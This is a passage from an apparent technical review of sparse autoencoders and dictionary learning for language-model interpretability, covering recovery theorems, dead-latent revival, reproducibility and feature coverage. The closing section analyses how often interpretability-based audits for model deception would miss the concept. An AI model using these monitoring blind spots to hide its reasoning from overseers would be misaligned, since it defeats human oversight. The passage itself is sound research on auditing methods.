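For equally common, evenly spread atoms, the conditions on the generating dictionary amount to S of order d/log K and coherence of order 1/log K. This scaling looks mild, but the constants again make the conditions much stricter. With the largest constants the paper allows, a dictionary of 131,072 equally common atoms with 64 active needs a coherence of about 0.0001 or less. No such dictionary exists in 4,096 dimensions, where the Welch bound requires a coherence of at least 0.0154. The main constant would have to fall from 42 to about 0.4 before the theorem could apply.

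### How much data a rare atom needs

Let π be the rate of the rarest atom and δ the target error, measured as the distance between learned and true atoms. The theorem needs about

N ≈ log K / (π³δ²)

new data vectors in every iteration. Ruetz and Schnass call this too pessimistic and expect that log K/(π^1.5 δ) would suffice. For equally common atoms, they expect K log K/δ.

The table uses K = 131,072 and δ = 0.1, which corresponds to an inner product of 0.995 with the true atom. For comparison, the last column shows how many times the atom would occur in 40 billion tokens, the amount Gao and colleagues used for their GPT-4 autoencoder.

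| Rate of the rarest atom | Vectors per iteration, proved | Vectors per iteration, expected | Occurrences among the expected number | Occurrences in 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10¹² | 3.7 million | 3,700 | 40 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion | 370,000 | 4,000 |

For an atom that occurs once per thousand tokens, the expected figure is a tiny fraction of the training run. For one that occurs once per 10 million, a single iteration would need more than 90 times as many tokens as the whole run. The proved figures are impractically large in both cases, even though they omit constants and a factor of S⁴, which is 17 million for S = 64.

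It is odd that a rarer atom should need more occurrences, not just more tokens. If learning an atom means averaging over the vectors that contain it, the number of occurrences needed should depend on the target error and hardly at all on π. Chatterji and Bartlett's theorem fits this expectation. It assumes all atoms are equally common, and the number of vectors needed grows as K/S, which is 1/π, so the number of occurrences hardly changes. With N = log K/(πδ), about 120 occurrences would be enough at either rate, and 4,000 would be plenty. The steeper dependence may come partly from the proof technique. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether 4,000 occurrences are enough for a feature that rare, and proving that some number is sufficient doesn't show that a smaller number would fail.

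The more serious limitation is that π is set by the rarest atom in the dictionary, so one atom that is too rare removes the guarantee for all the others, including very common ones. Ruetz and Schnass therefore proposed studying partial convergence, where most atoms are learned and some are not. They expect that in a random start, many of the learned atoms are matched clearly enough to converge, and that proving this would give the replacement methods in Schnass's earlier work a firmer basis. No such proof seems to have appeared. In September 2026, Christie and colleagues still described the guarantees for standard alternating methods as local.

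Peng and colleagues have a partial result of another kind. It concerns any dictionary whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size, regardless of how anyone found it. If the dictionary has m atoms, let T(m) be the sum of the rates of all true atoms beyond the m most common. An atom with rate pᵢ is then recovered whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. Common atoms no longer depend on rare ones being learned too, but the rare ones have to compete with the entire tail. If rates fall as i^(−α) with rank i, the theorem guarantees a number of atoms proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). For m = 131,072, that is about 360 when α = 2, 50 when α = 1.5 and 3 when α = 1.1, up to constants. Word frequencies have an α close to 1, where the guarantee nearly disappears. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than this, so the bound is loose.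 But dictionary training with many dead latents need not end anywhere near the best possible error, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

### Theorems about autoencoders themselves

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove what they believe is the first recovery theorem for a sparse autoencoder training algorithm in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. The practical version of the algorithm adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a target rate, much like the self-adjusting thresholds in Földiák's network. The theorem covers a version that fixes the bias and trains only the weights, which the encoder and decoder share. Under the theorem's conditions, every feature gets a matching latent within a constant number of steps.

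The proof requires a huge number of latents at the start, so that for each feature, at least one latent already points partly towards it by chance. For 384 features, three active at a time with equal weights and a target rate of 1%, the formula requires roughly 400 million latents. In experiments, about three per feature were enough. The authors explain this gap by the way real latents influence one another. Once one latent has learned a feature, the residual no longer contains it, so other latents are less likely to learn it too. The proof excludes this effect by making the autoencoder's output vanishingly small.

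Features must also occur at similar rates. Chen and colleagues tested this by making half of the features rarer than the other half. With a single target rate for all latents, recovery dropped sharply once the rare half occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common half. Dividing the latents into groups with different target rates helped, and many rare features were still recovered at a ratio below 0.1. This is evidence against giving all latents the same target rate, although features in a language model can differ in frequency by a factor of many thousands.

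In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze the minimum of the loss rather than how training reaches it. They assume independent, identically distributed features, tied weights and no biases. Their solution has the true feature directions as its weights, but it often computes the wrong code. In one example, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and have coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder computes 0.3, 0 and 0. The code becomes correct only in the limit where an input almost never contains more than one feature. They describe this as a failure to recover features, but in the terms used here, the dictionary is correct and the error is in the encoder.

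Their claim that this solution is unique in the sparse limit doesn't hold for ReLU. Suppose the features are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the autoencoder has four latents. Rotating all the latents by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction perfect, because two opposite latents can represent any value along their line. The loss is therefore still zero, even though the rotated dictionary contains none of the features. A limit of one active latent would rule out this dictionary, which needs two for an input with a single feature, but their loss contains no sparsity term.

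The table lists what each result assumes, leaving out constants.

| Result | Dictionary | Rates and supports | Sparsity level | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Known size, different codes give different data | Every support occurs | Known S | None | Only one dictionary fits |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright | Basis | Random, independent weights | Up to √d | None | Exact recovery |
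| Agarwal and others | Coherence about 1/√d | Equal rates | Up to d^(1/6) | Within 1/S² | Convergence |
| Arora and others (2015) | Low coherence | Equal rates | Almost √d | From clustering or a singular value decomposition | Convergence |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | Coherence about 1/√d, small entries | Equal rates for atoms and pairs | Up to √d | Entries within about 1/S | Convergence |
| Ruetz and Schnass | Coherence below 1/log K | Unequal rates, nearly independent | About d/log K | Within 1/log K, or one learned atom per true atom | Convergence to a limited accuracy |
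| Christie and colleagues | Orthogonal | Every support exactly once | Small compared with K | Random | All atoms, over many runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Random directions | Similar rates, little co-occurrence | Constant | Random, with very many latents | A latent for every feature |
| Cui and colleagues | Features interfere negatively or not at all | Independent, identical distributions | Almost always one or none | None | Correct codes at the minimum |
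| Peng and colleagues | Well-conditioned, size unknown | Unequal rates, no two always together | Known S | None, but near-optimal error | Atoms more common than the tail |

### Similar frequencies and random signs

Most of the results in the table assume that all atoms occur equally often, which is the easiest of their assumptions to reject for language. For a rare atom, the two results that allow unequal frequencies either require an unrealistic amount of data or guarantee nothing.

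Benchmarks for autoencoders hardly test this range. *SynthSAEBench* generates data with 16,384 features whose base rates fall from 40% to 0.05%. Its recommended training run has 200 million samples, so even a feature at the lowest base rate occurs about 100,000 times. None of the architectures it compares recovers the features perfectly, and a shortage of examples can't be the cause for most of them.

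The premise of random signs also fails, because latent activations are never negative, so the products of different atoms' weights in the averaging argument above don't average to zero. If features occur independently, the leftover terms for any atom add up to roughly a multiple of the mean activation vector, and subtracting the mean removes them. This centring therefore compensates for much of the failure, as well as helping to prevent dead latents. When features are correlated, each learned atom is still pulled towards the features that occur with it, even after centring.

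### Independent supports and feature absorption

Language-model features don't occur independently. Chen and colleagues require that when one feature is present, the probability that any other given feature is also present is well below 1/√K, where K is the number of features. For 131,072 features, 1/√K is 0.3%. A single feature that occurs on 1% of tokens violates this condition, even if it is independent of all the others. In their simulations, recovery collapsed near the predicted threshold.

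Hierarchies are the extreme case. Suppose a text about poodles is always also about dogs. Let the dog feature have direction d₁ and weight x₁, and the poodle feature direction d₂ and weight x₂. Then

x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ = (x₁ − x₂)d₁ + x₂(d₁ + d₂).

Both sides are the same vector. If the two weights are equal whenever the text mentions poodles, the first term on the right is zero. One latent with the direction d₁ + d₂ then represents both features and the dog latent doesn't fire, which is called feature absorption. The reconstruction is perfect and the code is sparser than the true one, so the wrong dictionary scores better on a training objective that rewards sparsity, and more data doesn't change that. The dog latent isn't dead, since it still fires for other breeds.

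Peng and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Chanin and others with identifying this rewriting as a possible source of absorption. The theorem for hierarchies by Peng and colleagues allows a child feature to be stronger than its parent, which rules out the rewriting above because x₁ − x₂ would sometimes be negative. Other rewritings remain possible, so the directions are still not unique. For common enough families, a near-optimal dictionary does recover the inputs on which each parent and child is active.

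They looked for this in autoencoders for two text embedding models, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the smallest dictionary for Google's Gemini embeddings, one latent detected nearly all inputs with the prefix "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of inputs with the prefix "ab" and 39% of those with "as". Separate latents detected these prefixes instead, and their decoder columns contained part of the "a" direction. Recovery of the general "a" feature improved again in the largest dictionaries.

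The larger dictionaries also had more active latents, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same sparsity level, the dip disappeared. At least in this example, the parent was lost because too few latents could fire, not because the dictionary was the wrong size.

### A known sparsity level

Most recovery theorems assume that S is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show what happens when it is set slightly too low. One of their toy models has five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. They initialised a BatchTopK autoencoder with the correct dictionary and set the average number of active latents to 1.8. Training moved the autoencoder away from that dictionary by mixing the first feature's direction into the latents for the other four. The mixed-in component was positive if the first feature tended to occur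 with the others and negative if it tended to be absent when they occurred.

This happened because the true dictionary did not minimise the loss. On their toy data with 50 features, they compared a trained autoencoder with the true dictionary, allowing each only five active latents instead of the correct 11. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88, so a better optimiser would not have fixed the problem. Comparing architectures by their error at a given sparsity can therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

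Too high a level also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low a level damaged all of them. When a rare feature's latent contains bits of many common features, it responds to those as well, so its activity is a poor sign that the rare feature is present.

The right number of active latents for a language model is unknown. When latents are mixtures, their decoder columns have larger inner products with arbitrary inputs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this to score different sparsity levels. In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true level of 11. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents. At 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, so there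 may not be a single correct level. Theorems that assume a fixed S don't cover that case, but death rates also rise when few latents may fire, which supports the advice to avoid very low levels.

### A known dictionary size

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but researchers usually assume that even large dictionaries are too small, so Peng and colleagues' theorem about undersized dictionaries is the most relevant. It predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms of smaller dictionaries and add rarer atoms.

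Their experiments fit this prediction fairly well. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, and features that fired more often were more likely to persist. Dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, used as a baseline, usually shared no directions and never shared more than 15%.

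But two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. An equal blend of two orthogonal atoms has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so a blend in the small dictionary can match a true atom in the larger one. Persistence at this threshold is therefore evidence that dictionaries find related directions, but not that they find the true atoms. These numbers also come from text embeddings, and token activations might give different ones.

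A dictionary can also be too large. Chen and colleagues call features identifiable if every alternative dictionary either matches them or splits some of them into several nearby directions. This is probably the most one can require without knowing K, but extra latents may then subdivide common features and leave rare ones uncovered.

### One direction for each feature

All these theorems assume that a feature is one direction with a varying weight. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and others showing that language models represent some concepts as circles. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single atom can represent it.

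The number of latents a circle takes up depends on how many can be active at once. If two can be active, three latents at 120 degrees reconstruct any point on the circle exactly. If the autoencoder uses only one active latent for the circle, it needs many directions to cover it. With n evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is about 3.3/n² of the squared length, so adding another latent always reduces it. The error is 5% for eight latents, 1.3% for 16 and 0.3% for 32.

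Circles therefore compete with rare features for latents. Suppose a circular concept occurs on 1% of tokens and an ordinary feature of the same strength occurs on one token in 10 million. Adding a latent to a circle that has n latents lowers the total error by 0.01 × 2π²/(3n³), and giving the rare feature its own latent lowers it by 10⁻⁷. Adding to the circle lowers the error more until the circle has nearly 90 latents. For curved surfaces of higher dimension, the error falls more slowly with n, so they can take up many more latents. An autoencoder could thus have no dead latents, keep improving as it grows, and still not represent the rare feature.

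### What carries over

The theorems that strictly apply to language models are mostly negative results, because these require few assumptions. Absorption is an algebraic identity that holds wherever one feature implies another with equal weight. No amount of data can separate two features that always occur together in fixed proportion. If too few latents are allowed to fire, the true dictionary need not minimise the loss.

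The convergence theorems can only guide practice. The clearest lesson from Ruetz and Schnass is that each true atom needs its own learned atom, which is a reason to check for duplicates early in training, and not only for dead latents. Their analysis also suggests reporting how often a feature occurs in the training data, because the total number of tokens is a poor indicator of whether a rare feature could have been learned. The tail condition of Peng and colleagues supports expecting common features to be learned first, and increasing the number of active latents along with the dictionary size.

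The guarantees of full recovery don't carry over to sparse autoencoders. The method for learning a basis doesn't either, because the dictionaries of interest have more atoms than dimensions, and the sample sizes the theorems require are unattainable for a realistic dictionary. No existing theorem guarantees or rules out a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, so the only way to find out is to test that feature.

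## What revival adds to a dictionary and what it can remove

A dictionary's completeness is the share of the model's features that have a matching latent. Nobody can measure it directly in a language model because nobody has a list of the features. Instead of checking a dictionary feature by feature, researchers usually track the number of dead latents and the reconstruction error, and hope that the dictionary becomes more complete as both fall. These metrics only measure how many latents are in use and how much of the activations the code leaves out.

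Rare features barely affect the reconstruction error. If a feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens with a typical weight x, leaving it out adds at most about px² to the average squared error. Omitting a feature that occurs once per 10 million tokens therefore adds a ten-thousandth as much error as omitting an equally strong one that occurs once per thousand. The number of dead latents doesn't depend on what the living ones represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the 7% death rate of OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder as a measure of how much of the dictionary is in use, and notes that matching latents to features takes further tests.

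### Similar death rates, different latents

Two autoencoders can have nearly the same death rate and error while their latents represent different things. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard encoder with one that scores latents by cosine similarity, which reduces the effect of input length. With AuxK, at least 99% of latents were alive in both autoencoders, and the variance the two explained differed by at most 0.4%. Yet the cosine version did 14.6% better on sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents can predict a known concept.

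Without AuxK, the standard encoder left 54% to 69% of latents dead in three layers of Gemma 2 2B, while the cosine version left at most 0.1% dead. AuxK can therefore almost eliminate this difference in death rates while the two encoders still differ in how well their latents capture concepts.

Even latents with random weights can stay alive and look meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. It counted a latent as dead if it fired less than once per million tokens. By that measure, 0.1% of latents were dead in the fully trained autoencoder, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder.

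The frozen versions also came close to the trained one on automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict when it fires. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, even though training never adjusted when they fire. A random direction overlaps with some features more than others, which may be enough for the inputs that activate it most strongly to share a theme. A revived latent could have a readable description for the same reason, without having learned a feature.

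### Recovery when the features are known

Synthetic data avoid this problem because researchers can compare each latent with the true features. In the standard version of *SynthSAEBench*, 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are active on each input. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Features are also correlated across hierarchies.

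The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of features. Even a perfect autoencoder of this size could match at most a quarter of the features. The main recovery score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages their cosine similarities. A second score, F1, measures how well a latent's firing predicts the presence of its best-matching feature. Both scores measure how accurate the latents are, but neither directly measures how completely they cover the true features.

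Matching pursuit autoencoders had no dead latents in any setting and explained the most variance, yet they scored poorly on both recovery measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the data poorly but had the best recovery scores, with a maximum F1 of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same data reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained the information needed to detect those features.

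To find out why matching pursuit did so badly, the researchers varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. The other autoencoders explained less of the variance as overlap increased, but matching pursuit explained more, even as its recovery scores fell. It picks whichever atom best fits the current residual, and when atoms overlap a lot, some atom will usually fit the leftover noise. This may also be why none of its latents died. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) likewise reports only two dead latents for matching pursuit but worse recovery than with its own method. A pursuit algorithm may therefore revive dead latents without finding features for them.

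When only a few latents could fire on each input, AuxK did not prevent dead latents in BatchTopK autoencoders, and Matryoshka autoencoders had even more of them. The increase was clearest with 15 active latents, fewer than half the true number of active features. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but they can't have been correct latents for rare features, because even a feature with the lowest base rate should occur about 500 times in the million samples used for the count.

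Modifying AuxK left fewer latents dead in the Matryoshka autoencoders and improved recovery, especially when few latents could fire on each input. Ordinary AuxK trains all dead latents on the full dictionary's residual, but the smallest nested dictionary, with only 128 latents, leaves a much larger residual. The modified version trains each dead latent on the residual of the smallest nested dictionary that contains it.

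This is some of the best evidence that revival can add correct latents, because the auxiliary loss trains only the dead ones. But a dead latent has an F1 of zero, so reviving it raises the average F1 even if it matches its feature badly. The averages don't show whether revived latents are as accurate as the others.

### What the dead window does to a rare latent

In a language model, a latent that never seems to fire may be working correctly. By the formula given earlier, a latent that fires on a fraction f of tokens has a probability of about e^(−fT) of not firing for T tokens. The table compares the 10-million-token window that Gao and colleagues typically use for AuxK with a window of 100 million. The 2023 resampling procedure used roughly the longer window: 12,500 steps of 8,192 activation vectors each.

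| Firing rate f | Silent for 10 million tokens | Silent for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.005% | Practically never |
| 10⁻⁷ | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 90% | 37% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 90% |

Resampling a latent erases whatever it has learned. With the longer window, a correct latent that fires once per 100 million tokens has a 37% chance of looking dead at each check. The 2023 procedure made four checks, so such a latent has an 84% chance of looking dead at least once.

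However, all four checks took place in the first tenth of training. By the last check, a feature this rare would have occurred only about eight times, so there was probably no correct latent to erase yet. Resampling does more damage if it continues late into training or uses a shorter window.

AuxK doesn't erase anything at once, but it stays active throughout training. With a 10-million-token window, a latent that fires once per 100 million tokens counts as dead 90% of the time. With batches of 4,096 tokens, it counts as dead for about 22,000 steps between firings. In a TopK autoencoder without encoder biases, even a correct latent has small positive pre-activations on many unrelated tokens, so AuxK can select it and train it on their residuals.

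By a rough calculation, the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder column and its original direction could fall to about 0.73 after 22,000 steps. This assumes that AuxK selects the latent in every batch, the learning rate is 0.0001, and Adam's steps push each weight up or down at random. A typical weight would then move by about 0.015, while the weights of a unit-length column in 4,096 dimensions are only about 0.016 in size. The column would move much further if the residuals pushed it consistently in one direction. The next occurrence of the rare feature provides only one batch of gradient to correct this drift.

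A longer window reduces the risk. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, T must be at least 3/f, which is 300 million tokens for a latent that fires once per 100 million. But a useless latent then also sits idle for 300 million tokens before revival starts. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes the cut-off more gradual by applying a similar auxiliary loss to latents that are underused but not yet dead. This may keep some latents from dying, but a correct latent for a rare feature also looks underused, so the loss could start changing it even earlier.

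Nobody seems to have tested directly whether revival destroys correct latents. A test on synthetic data would take little compute, because the chance of a false alarm depends only on fT, the product of a feature's frequency and the window length. Researchers could add features that occur once per million samples and shorten the window to 100,000 samples. The false-alarm rate would again be 90%, and each rare feature would still occur about 200 times in a training run of 200 million samples. Researchers could start one run with correct latents for these features and another with random ones, then measure how many correct latents revival destroys and how many it helps to find.

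### What revived latents represent

There also seems to be no study that follows individual revived latents to the end of training and checks what each one represents. Simon and colleagues tracked when dead latents recovered, but not what they came to represent. Their centring experiment increased the number of known biological concepts in a protein model's dictionary, but centring mostly prevents latents from dying rather than reviving them. Studies of AuxK usually report averages over all latents, so they don't show whether the revived ones have typical firing rates, duplicate living latents or respond to noise.

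Another experiment tested whether latents that look dead after training really are. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) sampled 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, listed as dead in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers worked out which output tokens each latent would promote and wrote prompts based on those tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP latents. Many of the activated latents were easy to interpret.

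The weights of these latents had not changed, so "dead" meant only that the original sample lacked text that would activate them. But a latent that fires on a prompt designed to trigger it doesn't necessarily detect a feature. If its encoder row and decoder column are similar, text related to what the latent promotes may activate it even if its direction is arbitrary. Prompts written for randomly chosen directions would provide a useful comparison.

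The encoder row can also help distinguish rare latents from useless ones. Anthropic found that the uninterpretable, almost never active latents in its early dictionaries put nearly all their encoder weight on a few neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. After the autoencoder subtracts its shared bias, these neurons are nearly constant, so weights on them act like a negative bias and keep the latent inactive. Ordinary latents had similar weights on the same neurons but also large weights on others. A training procedure could check for those other weights before resetting a latent, at least in autoencoders trained on MLP neurons.

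A low firing rate alone is a poor reason to replace a latent. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often latents fired and how interpretable they were. One of its most interpretable latents, for a raised hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high), fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. That is still far more often than a latent that never fires in a 10-million-token window.

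### Stitching larger dictionaries into smaller ones

Dictionaries can also lack features for reasons unrelated to dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* shows this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. To move from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, the researchers first added the larger dictionary's novel latents, which have no close match in the smaller one, and then swapped groups of similar latents. From 768 to 12,288 latents, both steps lowered reconstruction error on average.

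The improvement from adding novel latents shows that the smaller dictionaries were missing information, because latents that only divided existing ones more finely should not have helped. Part of the improvement may come from having more latents active on each input, since latents were added without removing any. The number of novel latents also depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose for a close match, which had to change from a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

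### Different seeds, different latents

Dictionaries of the same size also differ in the latents they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. They found the best one-to-one matching of latents between two runs, once using encoder rows and once using decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

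With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These unmatched latents numbered roughly 103,000, more than three times the size of one dictionary. Latents that fired least often were the least likely to be shared. Some unmatched latents had good descriptions. One, for example, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore seems to miss features that another run finds. Agreement between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

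Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction stabilizes long before the latents do. When they trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with 25 or 50 million tokens, its reconstruction was close to that of a reference trained with 500 million. But only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. They also proved that, with enough data, two runs will learn the same latents if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If runs still learn different latents with that much data, at least one of these conditions fails.

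Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to training, which can get stuck in many different local optima. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest that the solution itself often isn't unique either. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is higher than the earlier figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder columns had to match.

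The unstable latents spanned almost the same subspace in every run, but each run divided it along different directions. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Many of the unstable latents responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. On this account, an unmatched latent is often a different way of dividing the same space rather than a feature the other run missed.

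This doesn't settle the question for rare features. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 18,000 times in 10 million. Latents near the limit of a dead window are thousands of times rarer, and removing one would hardly change the average loss even if it detected something important.

Matching directions may also be the wrong test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing either latent in a matched pair has the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, more pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

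However, keeping latents active does not necessarily make a dictionary less reproducible. Chen and colleagues' method, which adjusts biases so that latents fire at target rates, produced more consistent latents across seeds than TopK did.

### Structure left in the residual

Researchers can also look for missing features in the residual, or reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this error from the original activation vector with a linear map. The map predicted about half of the error vector, and a similar map predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders mostly struggled to reconstruct the same contexts as smaller ones. Using gradient pursuit, a better inference method, only slightly reduced the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict.

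A predictable residual might consist of features that no latent has learned. If these lie in directions that the dictionary covers badly, a linear map can pick them out. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) proposes this hypothesis and applies the same test to autoencoders trained on text from a single domain. But a residual can be predictable even when no feature is missing. If an autoencoder reconstructs every vector as 90% of its true value, as a penalty on activations might cause it to do, the residual is exactly a tenth of the input and therefore perfectly predictable. The test also reveals little about rare features, because they have almost no effect on a linear map fitted to ordinary tokens.

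### The case for leaving latents dead

Some researchers argue that a smaller dictionary is better. If a dictionary already covers the common features, its spare latents, including revived ones, may learn narrower versions or combinations of those features. With three colours and three shapes, six latents could represent every coloured shape, using one latent for each colour and one for each shape. But a larger dictionary might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, because each input then needs only one active latent instead of two. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such splitting as a common result of making dictionaries larger.

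That paper's method repeatedly trains an autoencoder, scores the latents by their contribution to next-token prediction, and carries only the highest-scoring ones into the next round. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that this produced a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. A latent for a rare feature contributes little to prediction on average, so it is unlikely to be kept, however accurate it is.

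Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. In a TopK autoencoder for Pythia-70M with 16,384 latents and k = 40, only 1,699 latents survived. They counted a latent as alive if its encoder row and decoder column were at least slightly aligned, regardless of whether it fired. The share of living latents that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The number that reappeared also rose, from fewer than 330 to about 600, so the higher share didn't come only from removing irreproducible latents.

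The surviving latents also seemed better for steering, but only when latents without a valid description were excluded. In steering, researchers add a latent's decoder column to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary autoencoder and 13.0% for the pruned one. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary autoencoder had a valid description, compared with 185 of the 300 from the pruned autoencoder. If the other 115 count as failures, the pruned autoencoder's success rate falls to 8.0%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

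The weight penalty also works against rare latents. Suppose a latent fires at rate f on inputs of length ‖y‖, its decoder column has unit length, and the penalty has strength λ. At best, its encoder row points along those inputs. If s is the row's length and x the correct activation, training minimises

f(x − s‖y‖)² + λs².

The resulting activation is x multiplied by f‖y‖²/(f‖y‖² + λ). The penalty therefore halves the activation of a latent with f = λ/‖y‖² and shrinks the activations of rarer latents more. Under TopK, a smaller pre-activation also makes the latent less likely to fire.

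Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,700 latents to check. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a way to improve reproducibility without shrinking the dictionary. They pooled latents from several runs, filled a new 16,384-latent dictionary with those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. But this selection also favours common features if rare ones are less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose's results suggest.

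Leaving dead latents alone during training is safer for rare features than resetting them or penalising their weights, but it wastes capacity if they are useless. Deleting them afterwards saves memory and doesn't change the reconstruction of any text on which they don't fire. Deletion still needs care, because the experiment with specially written prompts shows that some of the deleted latents might have fired on text that the sample did not contain.

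## Coverage of features that matter for safety

An incomplete dictionary can still help a researcher describe a language model, because each correct latent is useful regardless of what the others miss. But a safety auditor often wants to draw conclusions from latents that don't fire, such as inferring that the model was not representing deception because no deception latent fired on a transcript. The reliability of that inference depends on the miss rate, which is the chance that no latent alerts the auditor when the concept is present.

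Suppose the auditor initially gives deception a probability of 50%, and the latents never raise false alarms. If no deception latent activates, the probability falls to about 5% with a miss rate of 5%, to 29% with a miss rate of 40%, and only to 47% with a miss rate of 90%. Missing latents are only one source of misses. The dictionary must contain a suitable latent, the encoder must activate it on the right tokens, and the auditor must know what it represents. If each of these steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the miss rate is 49%.

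### How common a concept must be to get a latent

In the best-known measurement of coverage, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that named a concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a human judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

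Templeton and colleagues tested coverage more systematically with 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counting how often each name appeared in text resembling the training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In all three Claude dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million living latents, that is roughly once per 12 million tokens. They extrapolate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living latents.

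They speculate that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. If the nth most common concept occurs at a rate proportional to 1/n, a dictionary that covers the N most common concepts has a frequency cut-off proportional to 1/N.

The rule is hard to apply to the concepts auditors care about because it comes from single words that a text search can count, and no single word stands for "the model is hiding something from its user". A reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" can together identify New York City.

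Nobody seems to have repeated this count on a newer production model. The closest later results, from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* and from Paulo and Belrose, also show that SAEs learn common features more consistently than rare ones, but neither gives a cut-off. The total number of features is just as uncertain. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its synthetic features are about as crowded as a billion features would be in Gemma 2 2B. If a model did have a billion features, 12 million latents could match at most 1.2% of them.

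### A concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens

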